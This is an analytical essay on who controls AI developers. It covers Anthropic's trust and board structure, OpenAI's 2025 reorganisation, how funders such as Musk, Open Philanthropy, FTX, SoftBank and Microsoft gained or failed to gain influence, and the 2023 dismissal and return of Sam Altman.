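The trust gained this power in stages. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, ordinary shareholders would lose the power to elect most of the board no later than May 2027, or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Raising money faster therefore brought that date forward. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor, in an online discussion of the trust.

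The board has seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the company fills them after the listing:

1. The trust elects three directors.
2. Shareholders elect three, and the founders have a majority of those votes.
3. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

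If the trust wants a new chief executive and the three directors elected by the founders disagree, the trust's own three directors need the seventh to join them. If the seventh refuses, the trust cannot bring in a more willing replacement unless the nominating committee agrees. The founders likewise cannot gain a fourth seat without a candidate the trust has nominated. If the seventh seat fell vacant and the two sides could not agree on anyone, the board could split three to three.

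Several reports of the listing nevertheless describe the trust as choosing a majority of the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits it with choosing four of the seven and with the power to stop some company decisions. The trust has that majority as long as it and the founders agree on the seventh director, but the majority would matter most when they disagree.

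### Overruling the trust

In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety practices of AI companies, argued that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the company had not published the details. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

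That override would have been valuable to a funder with voting shares, and it may have made the trust easier for investors to accept. They were worried about boards that were not accountable to anyone with money at stake. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen at the company, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

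thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust under the structure adopted for its listing. Employees take part through Class E shares, which have no claim on the company's value and carry votes only on certain special matters. The number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares employees have pledged to charity. The employees with the most say over the trust are therefore those who have pledged the most, which presumably makes them less likely to overrule it for financial reasons.

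Amazon and Google gain nothing from this version, since their shares carry no general votes and they hold no employee shares. They could still try to persuade Anthropic's founders and staff, who own a lot of its stock and would lose money if a cloud company withdrew its support. Owning stock gives employees a financial reason to listen, as in the "superstakeholders" argument about OpenAI's staff.

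### What happens when founders leave

Class F has no expiry date, but it ends, along with Class E, once enough of the seven have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board then divides into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so shareholders vote on only about a third of the seats in any year. An investor who bought most of the voting shares would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors whom shareholders elect.

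The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, because the founders could no longer choose three directors or outvote everyone else. Class A shareholders would elect the remaining directors. Amazon and Google would still have no votes on their Class N shares, but anyone who bought those shares from them would have votes, so outside investors would gain voting power as the two companies sold their shares.

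According to the prospectus, the directors would still have to balance shareholders' interests with Anthropic's public benefit mission if the trust's Class T stock ceased to exist or passed to someone with no commitment to that mission. This requirement leaves them a good deal of room for judgement. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor quoted by Head Topics, thought the real test would come when pursuing the public benefit became expensive.

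### Whether the founders or the trust hold the power

Many critics believe Anthropic's trust matters less than it appears to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said it had only a limited ability to hold the company to account on matters such as AI safety. The writer thezvi expected the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

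The founders' formal rights support this view. They choose three directors, have an effective veto over a fourth, decide general votes and can overrule the trust if enough employees join them. Their informal advantage may be larger. They manage the company, so they know far more about its models than the trustees, who work elsewhere. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trust's chance of being informed is low, so it will usually have to approve what the founders recommend.

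One reply is that the founders cannot form a board majority without a director nominated by the trust, so the trust can block them even if it cannot direct them. Another is that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their motive to put profit before the mission. The first reply is stronger, because a pledge to donate money does not stop someone from wanting to run a large and successful company.

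The two sides of this dispute mostly agree about funders. Whether the founders or the trustees have more power, neither group answers to Amazon or Google. But founder control has a drawback as a defence against funders, because four people can decide any general vote. A funder that persuaded those four would not need to win over thousands of shareholders. The main obstacle would then be the trust, which could resist only as far as it controlled the board.

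### OpenAI since October 2025

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that had controlled the company's predecessor, held about 26%. Of the two, only the Foundation appoints the board.

Both percentages have probably fallen since then. If OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its $122 billion funding round in March 2026, the new investors bought about 14% of it. A holder with 27% who bought nothing in the round would drop to about 23%, and one with 26% to about 22%. These stakes would be slightly larger if Amazon never paid the conditional part of its commitment. The drop affects the holders' wealth but not control of the company, because the Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

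The comparison is an imperfect way to separate the effect of money from the effect of rights, because the Foundation did not buy its stake but received it in exchange for its position in the old structure, where it already had control. Microsoft, which supplied more than $13 billion, got a slightly larger share of the value but no power to choose who runs the company.

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation also have different incentives. The trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises, while a 22% stake in OpenAI would be worth nearly $190 billion. The Foundation can spend that money on its charitable purposes, but it also gets richer if a risky product raises OpenAI's value. Eldar and Orberg are concerned about non-profits that depend on the investors in their businesses. Their concern applies here in a milder form, because the Foundation is itself an owner.

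A paper discussed by Fortune judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though not because it had removed the conflict between mission and profit. One expert interviewed by the magazine worried that if OpenAI's structure lowered its share price when it went public, the company might go back to the state attorneys general and ask them to change the agreement of October 2025. Investors would then have influenced the structure without voting, by being unwilling to pay as much. Anthropic's successful offering makes this less likely, since it shows that investors will pay a high price for shares with little power.

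### Where founders or a parent company have the votes

At Meta and SpaceX, one founder's share of the votes far exceeds his share of the company because both companies use supervoting shares, which carry several votes each. Zuckerberg's Meta shares have ten votes each, so he can own about 13% of the company and still decide every general vote. The Straits Times contrasted SpaceX, where the listing concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic, where seven people have to reach a majority.

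The shareholders who own the other 87% of Meta have little power over its decisions, and they could not make it change course on children's safety. For years, the company resisted shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, and the shareholders' persistence may have added to the public pressure.

Founders who sell supervoting shares lose votes, a weakness that Anthropic's Class F share does not have. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they held. A founder with shares worth $100 million would then have half that value in non-voting shares, which he could sell for $50 million without losing any votes. A shareholder sued almost at once. The Legal 500 compared Meta's plan with a similar attempt by the internet company Cloudflare,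 whose founders ended up in court because they tried to strengthen their control seven years after going public, but it expected Meta to do better because Zuckerberg already had control under Meta's charter.

DeepMind is the main example of a funder buying control. Google acquired the London laboratory in 2014, reportedly for well under $1 billion. A sole owner elects every director and can replace them, so Google needs no consultation right or observer's seat at DeepMind. It also decides how much decision-making to leave to the researchers. Twelve years later, Google agreed to spend about $10 billion in a single transaction on Anthropic shares. That larger payment brought it no formal authority, because the shares do not let it vote for any director.

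### Consultation, board seats and information

A funder without votes may have other ways to take part in decisions. The best source on these is the Federal Trade Commission's staff report on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships. It uses documents up to September 2024, before OpenAI's reorganisation and Anthropic's listing, so some of the rights it describes may have changed or ended.

FTC staff found that partnerships with AI developers gave the cloud companies significant equity and a share of the developers' revenue. Public reports at the time described Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting. The staff knew of no public statement about what kind of ownership Microsoft had in OpenAI, though Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. At least some of the companies saw a full takeover of the developer as a possibility, while others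 were less receptive to the idea.

At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's top executives to consult with or advise the developer. Internal documents also described a partner that had input on some of the developer's decisions and received advance notice of important ones. Staff thought these rights might let cloud companies influence developers, though the rights varied in how much they could affect daily operations and how far the companies had used them. Advance notice matters because a funder that learns of a plan early can object before the developer has committed to it.

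Board membership was less common. Microsoft had only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, though Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023. A director owes a legal duty to each company he serves, so Hoffman was not simply Microsoft's representative. But he could have understood what each side wanted better than someone who attended only one board's meetings.

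After giving up its observer's seat in 2024, Microsoft said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI and meet with it regularly. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had access to a good deal of their partners' private business information. One company could follow its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data.

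Information of this kind makes it easier to use every other right. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's uninformed board, a cloud company may know enough to judge a proposal but have no power to reject it. Its advice will carry some weight if the developer thinks the advice is sound or expects to be worse off for ignoring it. The study shows that cloud companies had the opportunity to influence developers, but not how often they succeeded, because it records no case in which a developer changed its mind after a consultation.

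The published report omits much of the detail needed for further analysis. To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised the companies' information, so readers learn that "at least one" partnership had a right but often cannot tell which. Staff also blacked out several passages, including how partners divided revenue, one company's comments about acquiring its developer, and the subjects on which one cloud company could give its views. Those subjects matter because a right to comment on the developer's budget would be quite different from a right to comment on its choice of chip supplier.

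The commission's members disagreed about how much to infer from such limited evidence. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, explained in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he voted to publish the report because the public deserved to understand the partnerships. But he dissented from its fifth section, in which staff discussed how the deals might affect competition. He objected that a study of three partnerships among five companies, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions, and he advised people to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

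His objection does not apply to the fourth section's findings on equity, board seats and consultation, which describe what the contracts contained. He also shared the concern that large technology companies might control AI developers to weaken future competitors. A company could try to do this through contracts as well as votes, which is one reason to look beyond a developer's share register.

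## What donations, passive stakes and conditional investments bought

Four deals made between 2016 and 2025 help show whether a funder has ever used money to win something it had no vote on, which a list of current vote holders doesn't show. The deals are useful because in each the funder had some reason to expect influence.

| Funder | Sum | What came with the money | Decision at issue | Outcome |
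|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million to OpenAI from 2017 | A board seat for its director | How OpenAI handled safety and governance | No known decision that the seat changed |
| Elon Musk | About $38 million to OpenAI, 2016–2020 | Joint chair of the board, but no written contract | Who would control a for-profit OpenAI, and later whether it could exist | Co-founders refused him control, and a court dismissed his claims as too late |
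| FTX | $500 million to Anthropic in 2021 | About 7.8% of the company | None known | FTX's bankruptcy estate sold most of the stake |
| SoftBank and co-investors | Up to $40 billion to OpenAI in 2025 | A right to halve the sum if OpenAI did not reorganise | How OpenAI would divide its profits | OpenAI reorganised and SoftBank paid in full |

### A grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker whose causes include reducing risks from advanced AI, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017. It planned to pay $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it wished. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director.

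Open Philanthropy valued the influence more than the research its money would pay for. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger grant in response. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

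OpenAI could have managed without Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy disliked supplying too large a part of any organisation's budget, and it was comfortable funding OpenAI because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Musk alone was giving about twice as much per year. Resource dependence theory would therefore predict that Open Philanthropy had little power, while the view based on written rights predicts that it had what a single director normally has, which is a vote, early knowledge of plans and a chance to argue. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, the board had eight members in 2020, so Karnofsky could not have decided anything alone.

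It is hard to tell whether Karnofsky changed anything. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, but there is no public record of him and the other directors disagreeing. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, while he was a director, and his vote probably made no difference to that decision, whether he favoured or opposed it.

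The two organisations were also close before the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky might have influenced OpenAI through these relationships without a grant.

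Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board lasted longer than the three years of planned payments. According to Loeber, he left in the autumn of 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic and he saw a potential conflict. A director normally keeps his vote whether or not his organisation is still paying, so written rights explain the extra months better than OpenAI's dependence on the funding does. But Open Philanthropy had described the seat as Karnofsky's and mentioned no right to choose his successor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board shortly before he left, and OpenAI (2021) introduced her as a policy expert from Georgetown University.

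### Musk's donations and his bid for control

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and co-chaired its board with Sam Altman. He gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. A January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw) treats these figures as undisputed. His lawyer had earlier put the total at about $45 million (Fortune, 2025).

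Much of the money passed through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that legally own whatever a donor puts in, so the donor can only recommend where it goes. Before OpenAI received the assets, the funds told Musk that he would no longer control them.

In 2017 the founders concluded that building human-level AI would cost far more than donors would give. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted one too, provided that he owned most of it, controlled it and was its chief executive. He had registered a company for this purpose in September 2017. OpenAI is Musk's opponent in court and chose which emails to publish. But according to the judge's summary of the undisputed facts, Musk insisted throughout that OpenAI should remain philanthropic.

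The evidence that Musk wanted control is stronger than the evidence about which structure he preferred. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, wrote in September 2017 that he sounded close to non-negotiable about owning 50% to 60%. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which Sutskever and Brockman objected that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk promised he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. The co-founders evidently put little trust in an unwritten promise.

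Musk's money was important at that moment. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's computing cluster from 600 chips to 5,000. He estimated that the equipment would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Musk's donations of $20 million a year would have covered both. On 20 September, Musk wrote that the others should either commit firmly to staying or "go do something on your own", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed. OpenAI says that he withheld money during the talks and that another backer, Reid Hoffman, paid for salaries and operations.

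Altman answered the threat the next day, saying he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman gave Musk a similar assurance. In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit company, and that if they claimed to be committed to the non-profit and then changed it three months later, "it was a lie". So the prospect of losing Musk's money probably affected what the founders told him. It may also have delayed the for-profit company, which they did not announce until March 2019, but they would have needed time to find other investors anyway.

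Musk did not get control, though. In January 2018 he predicted certain failure unless OpenAI merged into Tesla, his car company, and he left the board the following month. Resource theory explains this poorly, since one of OpenAI's largest donors lost the argument he cared about most. Dependence theory explains it better, because Hoffman could pay OpenAI's bills for a while and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019. Musk's formal position also helps explain it. Brockman noted that accepting Musk's terms would take away the others' ability to choose, which suggests they still had it under the existing board.

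Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent after he left, which came to just under $10 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI moved all its staff and substantially all the intellectual property the non-profit had developed into the new for-profit company. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, though he did ask OpenAI to state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the new company. The rent payments gave him no leverage because he hadn't made them conditional on any of OpenAI's decisions.

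### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case in June and sued again in August, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that he had donated on two conditions: that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a non-profit (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped OpenAI break those conditions.

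Neither term was in a signed contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without one, his lawyer said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". A law professor told Fortune that a donor with no binding contract cannot control whether a non-profit converts.

The judge still let the case go to trial. OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, which is money given for a stated charitable purpose. She replied that California courts have let donors do this alongside the attorney general. In a 2005 case, a foundation that had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, was able to sue when the university failed to fill the post with someone qualified. But the foundation had specified that the money would pass to another medical school if the university didn't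 meet its conditions, while Musk had to prove his conditions from emails and conversations.

Musk never got a ruling on the merits of his claims. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day. The deadlines fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk had complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, so it would have been hard to argue that he found out much later. The judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

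Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions once they found that a claim was filed too late, as *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language law-firm article on Mondaq, notes. The case therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke a promise and whether an informal understanding can bind a charity that accepts a gift. A future donor could still win on similar facts by suing sooner.

Musk said he would appeal, but because other claims in the case are unresolved, he first needs the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he lost. He asked for one on 19 May. According to the Mondaq article, which covers events up to August, she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published on 26 November, mentions only that he intends to appeal. In July the judge appointed a mediator for the remaining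 claims, most of which concern competition law (MLex, 2026). A trial in Texas in March 2027 belongs to a separate case, brought by Musk's companies.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021, more than thirteen times what Musk gave OpenAI. The size of the investment does not show that FTX had much influence. Anthropic had not published its shareholder agreements, so it is unclear whether FTX's shares carried votes. Even with votes, FTX could rarely have decided anything by itself, because its stake was about 7.8%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

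After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate had to sell assets to repay customers. A group of customers objected to selling the Anthropic shares, but a Delaware judge approved the sale in early 2024 after the two sides reached a compromise. The estate then arranged to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers, according to The Block. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* put the proceeds at $884 million, or about $30 a share. The largest buyer, a company tied to Abu Dhabi's investment fund Mubadala, took more than half of the shares. BTW Media reported that the sale covered about two-thirds of the stake, which would make the whole stake worth roughly $1.3 billion.

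FTX's stake in Anthropic kept its value when FTX failed. The estate could sell its claim on Anthropic's profits to unrelated buyers, which it could not have done with a friendly relationship with Anthropic's managers. Anthropic also had no need to win FTX back as an investor, since Amazon and Google had agreed late in 2023 to invest billions of dollars.

FTX's stake in Anthropic is a weak test of whether a passive shareholder has a say, because the two are not known to have disagreed on any decision. Explanations based on dependence and on written rights both predict that a shareholder in this position will have little influence, so the case doesn't help decide between them. It is evidence mainly against resource theory, and only to the extent that FTX would have wanted something different from what Anthropic did.

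### How a conditional investment works

SoftBank held most of its money back at first. Under the agreement it signed on 31 March 2025, it and its co-investors would pay OpenAI in two instalments. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms:

1. In April 2025, OpenAI would receive $10 billion whatever happened.
2. In December 2025, it would receive up to $30 billion more if it had completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026.
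3. If it had not, the second instalment would be $10 billion.

OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion by missing the deadline, more than its revenue that year. A clause that lets an investor reclaim money already paid would work similarly, because the developer could not be sure of keeping the money until it had met the condition.

When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it established an order for paying out profits, known as a waterfall. Investors and employees were to be paid first, up to a limit, and the non-profit was to receive the rest. Microsoft's first $1 billion could earn it at most $20 billion, and OpenAI testified that the overall limit was "north of $250 billion". In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with shares, which have no limit on returns, and the non-profit received about 26% of them.

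The table compares what the non-profit would receive under each arrangement, using $250 billion as the limit.

| Total profits paid out | Non-profit's part under the 2019 limit | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $150 billion | $104 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

The two arrangements give the same result at about $338 billion. Above that, the change moves money from the non-profit to the other shareholders, and investors who expected OpenAI to become enormously profitable had good reason to insist on it. These sums are rough, because the real limit was higher than $250 billion and the part covering Microsoft's 2023 investment grew by 20% a year from 2025.

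SoftBank also obtained better protection if OpenAI did badly. Until the reorganisation, it held rights that would convert into preferred shares of the new company. Those shares would carry a liquidation preference, which would let SoftBank recover what it had paid before ordinary shareholders received anything in a sale. If an investor paid $30 billion for 10% of a company that later sold for $100 billion, ordinary shares would return $10 billion, while preferred shares of this kind would return the full $30 billion. The preference disappears if the company goes public, because the shares then become ordinary ones.

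OpenAI met the condition in October 2025. SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion on 26 December, bringing its stake in the company to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### Whether the condition caused the reorganisation

The plan to restructure OpenAI predated SoftBank's investment. The court order in Musk's case cites documents from February 2022, three years before the deal, in which Altman shared plans with Microsoft for changing OpenAI's structure, partly to remove the non-profit from formal control. OpenAI had also announced a reorganisation in December 2024. Judged by what OpenAI would otherwise have done, SoftBank's condition probably did more to speed up the restructuring than to cause it.

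Carrying out its threat might have hurt SoftBank. It was buying shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, including the new money, and investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. By cutting its payment, SoftBank would have given up shares that were rising quickly in value. OpenAI's managers could have guessed that SoftBank would extend the deadline rather than lose the investment, but a wrong guess could have lost the company $20 billion.

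The condition was also narrower than some reports suggested. NBC Philadelphia reported that OpenAI had to become fully for-profit to receive all of the money. SoftBank's published terms concern how OpenAI would divide its profits and do not mention who would choose its directors, so OpenAI could satisfy the investors and still leave the non-profit in charge.

### What the attorneys general required

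OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both enforce charity law. During 2025 OpenAI negotiated with regulators and investors over how much control the non-profit's board would keep over the business, according to Fortune (2026). The attorneys general approved the reorganisation that October, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

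The main concession was over control, as the agreement with regulators left the non-profit's board in charge, according to Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, says its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the organisation, including the for-profit company. Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, has since joined that committee and become an observer on the company's board.

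The Foundation's control may be weaker in practice, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board, as Inside Philanthropy (2026) noted. Directors who approve a plan at the company are unlikely to overrule it at the Foundation.

Even so, this is the best evidence in the four cases that an outsider changed a decision. OpenAI had considered ending the non-profit's formal control but kept it. The attorneys general had contributed nothing to OpenAI, so resource theory cannot explain their influence. The view based on written rights explains it easily, since the law gave them authority over charitable assets. Dependence theory can also explain it, because OpenAI needed an approval it could not get elsewhere. The regulators may not have been the only cause, however. Musk's lawsuit was under way throughout the negotiations, and in March 2025 the judge had refused to block the conversion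 but offered him an early trial, which gave OpenAI another reason to be careful.

SoftBank's deadline may have helped the regulators, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if the argument over the non-profit's role went on too long, while the attorneys general had no such deadline. An investor's pressure to finish quickly can make a developer more willing to accept someone else's terms.

### Two threats to stop paying

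Musk in 2017 and SoftBank in 2025 both still had money to give, but only SoftBank got what it asked for. One difference is that a single wealthy backer could cover Musk's $5 million a quarter for a while, whereas few investors could have supplied $20 billion at short notice. Another is that OpenAI had signed SoftBank's condition in advance and could plan for it, while Musk made his threat during a quarrel, with no contract specifying what would satisfy him.

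The demands also differed. Musk wanted the other founders to hand over control, while SoftBank wanted a change that the managers had been planning for years. SoftBank met very little resistance, so its success is weaker evidence of a funder's power than one might expect from the sums involved. Nobody knows whether the same $20 billion would have made Altman accept a chief executive chosen by SoftBank.

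SoftBank gave up this kind of leverage when it made its last payment. Amazon still has some through its conditional $35 billion, which gives OpenAI a reason to go public that it would not have if Amazon had paid everything at once.

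## November 2023: whether Microsoft's money decided who ran OpenAI

SoftBank asked for a change that OpenAI's managers had already planned. But in November 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, disagreed with OpenAI's board about who should run the company, and Microsoft got the outcome it wanted. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

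Elon Musk's lawyers later argued that Microsoft had swayed the board without holding any formal role. Musk's lawsuit also brought out most of the evidence, including text messages, depositions and trial testimony from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The record is partial because his lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case.

### What Microsoft had paid and what it could decide

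Microsoft had committed $13 billion by November 2023: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to the court order published by FindLaw. But it had not paid all of this. The day after the dismissal, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that the $10 billion was due in instalments, with much of it to come as cloud computing rather than cash.

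Microsoft's investment had not given it a vote or a board seat. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that Microsoft did have approval rights over some major decisions, such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Under the 2019 agreement, these decisions needed the consent of investors who had supplied most of the money, and Microsoft had supplied 85%. GeekWire's examples do not include the choice of chief executive, and the directors did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman.

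Microsoft had more influence over commercial decisions. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wanted OpenAI to reach this figure before Microsoft invested again. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of more investment changed what OpenAI did, although Altman may have wanted the revenue anyway and used Microsoft's request as a convenient justification.

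### The five days

The board had six members. The four who voted to dismiss Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

The four had prepared in secret. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, Sutskever said that one of the other three, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting evidence. He sent the three a 52-page memo by disappearing email, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

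Events then moved quickly. All times are Pacific.

- Thursday 16 November: The directors told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive.
- Friday 17 November: Murati warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, which they did at noon. The board announced the dismissal immediately, stating that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman and several researchers resigned by that night.
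- Saturday 18 November: At 8:25 p.m., Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary and could file the papers on Monday morning.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate his return. The board refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
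- Monday 20 November: More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The number later reached 745. Both Murati and Sutskever signed, as Gulf News reported.
- Tuesday 21 November: The two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, without a seat on the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

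Microsoft's public statements remained friendly to OpenAI throughout, even as it prepared to hire the leaders OpenAI had dismissed. On Friday, Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and to Murati's team. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), which announced that Altman was joining Microsoft, Nadella also said he looked forward to working with Shear.

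### What employees stood to gain or lose

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sellers expected it to close as soon as the next month. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reports that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part expected the sale to fail or the price to drop.

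The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, according to Best of AI. If current employees had sold all of those shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, but former employees and investors could also sell. The money had not yet been wired, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly collapse unless Altman came back. Newsio (2023) reported that the sale went ahead at the same valuation after his return.

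The staff might not have lost much money by joining Microsoft. Microsoft calculated that hiring them and matching their pay and unvested OpenAI shares would cost about $25 billion. That is about $32 million per employee, and almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over four years. But Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition long afterwards. The employees who signed the letter wrote only that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, so they may not have known how much they would get.

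### Why the board gave way

Microsoft, the staff and the other investors all wanted Altman back, and the order of events helps to separate the pressure each one applied. That order suggests that the employees' threat to leave was decisive and that Microsoft's job offer made the threat much more credible.

Microsoft's existing contribution explains less of the outcome than its size might suggest. OpenAI needed Microsoft's servers and the instalments it had not yet paid just as much on Friday as on Tuesday, yet the board held out all weekend and then appointed someone other than Altman as chief executive. The messages and testimony that GeekWire reported contain no threat to cut off money or computing, although directors who knew how much OpenAI needed the servers would not have needed an explicit one.

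Microsoft also had strong reasons not to carry out such a threat. It had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub. Nadella testified at the trial that by investing, Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. If Microsoft had done only what its contract required, the board would still have faced angry employees, but those employees would have had nowhere obvious to go.

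Microsoft's job offer strengthened the employees' bargaining position and weakened the board's between Sunday and Tuesday. An employee who resigned alone would have given up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone and had servers ready, so the staff could leave together and continue similar work. If they had left, the board would have been running a company without researchers.

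The employees had other options. Courthouse News reported that Nadella testified he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. A new company would have needed investors and chips, and many employees might not have waited for it. Without Microsoft's offer, the threat to leave would probably have developed more slowly and involved fewer people, giving the board more time to find replacements. Any company with enough money and chips could have made a similar offer, but Microsoft was best placed because its earlier investments had given it rights to OpenAI's technology.

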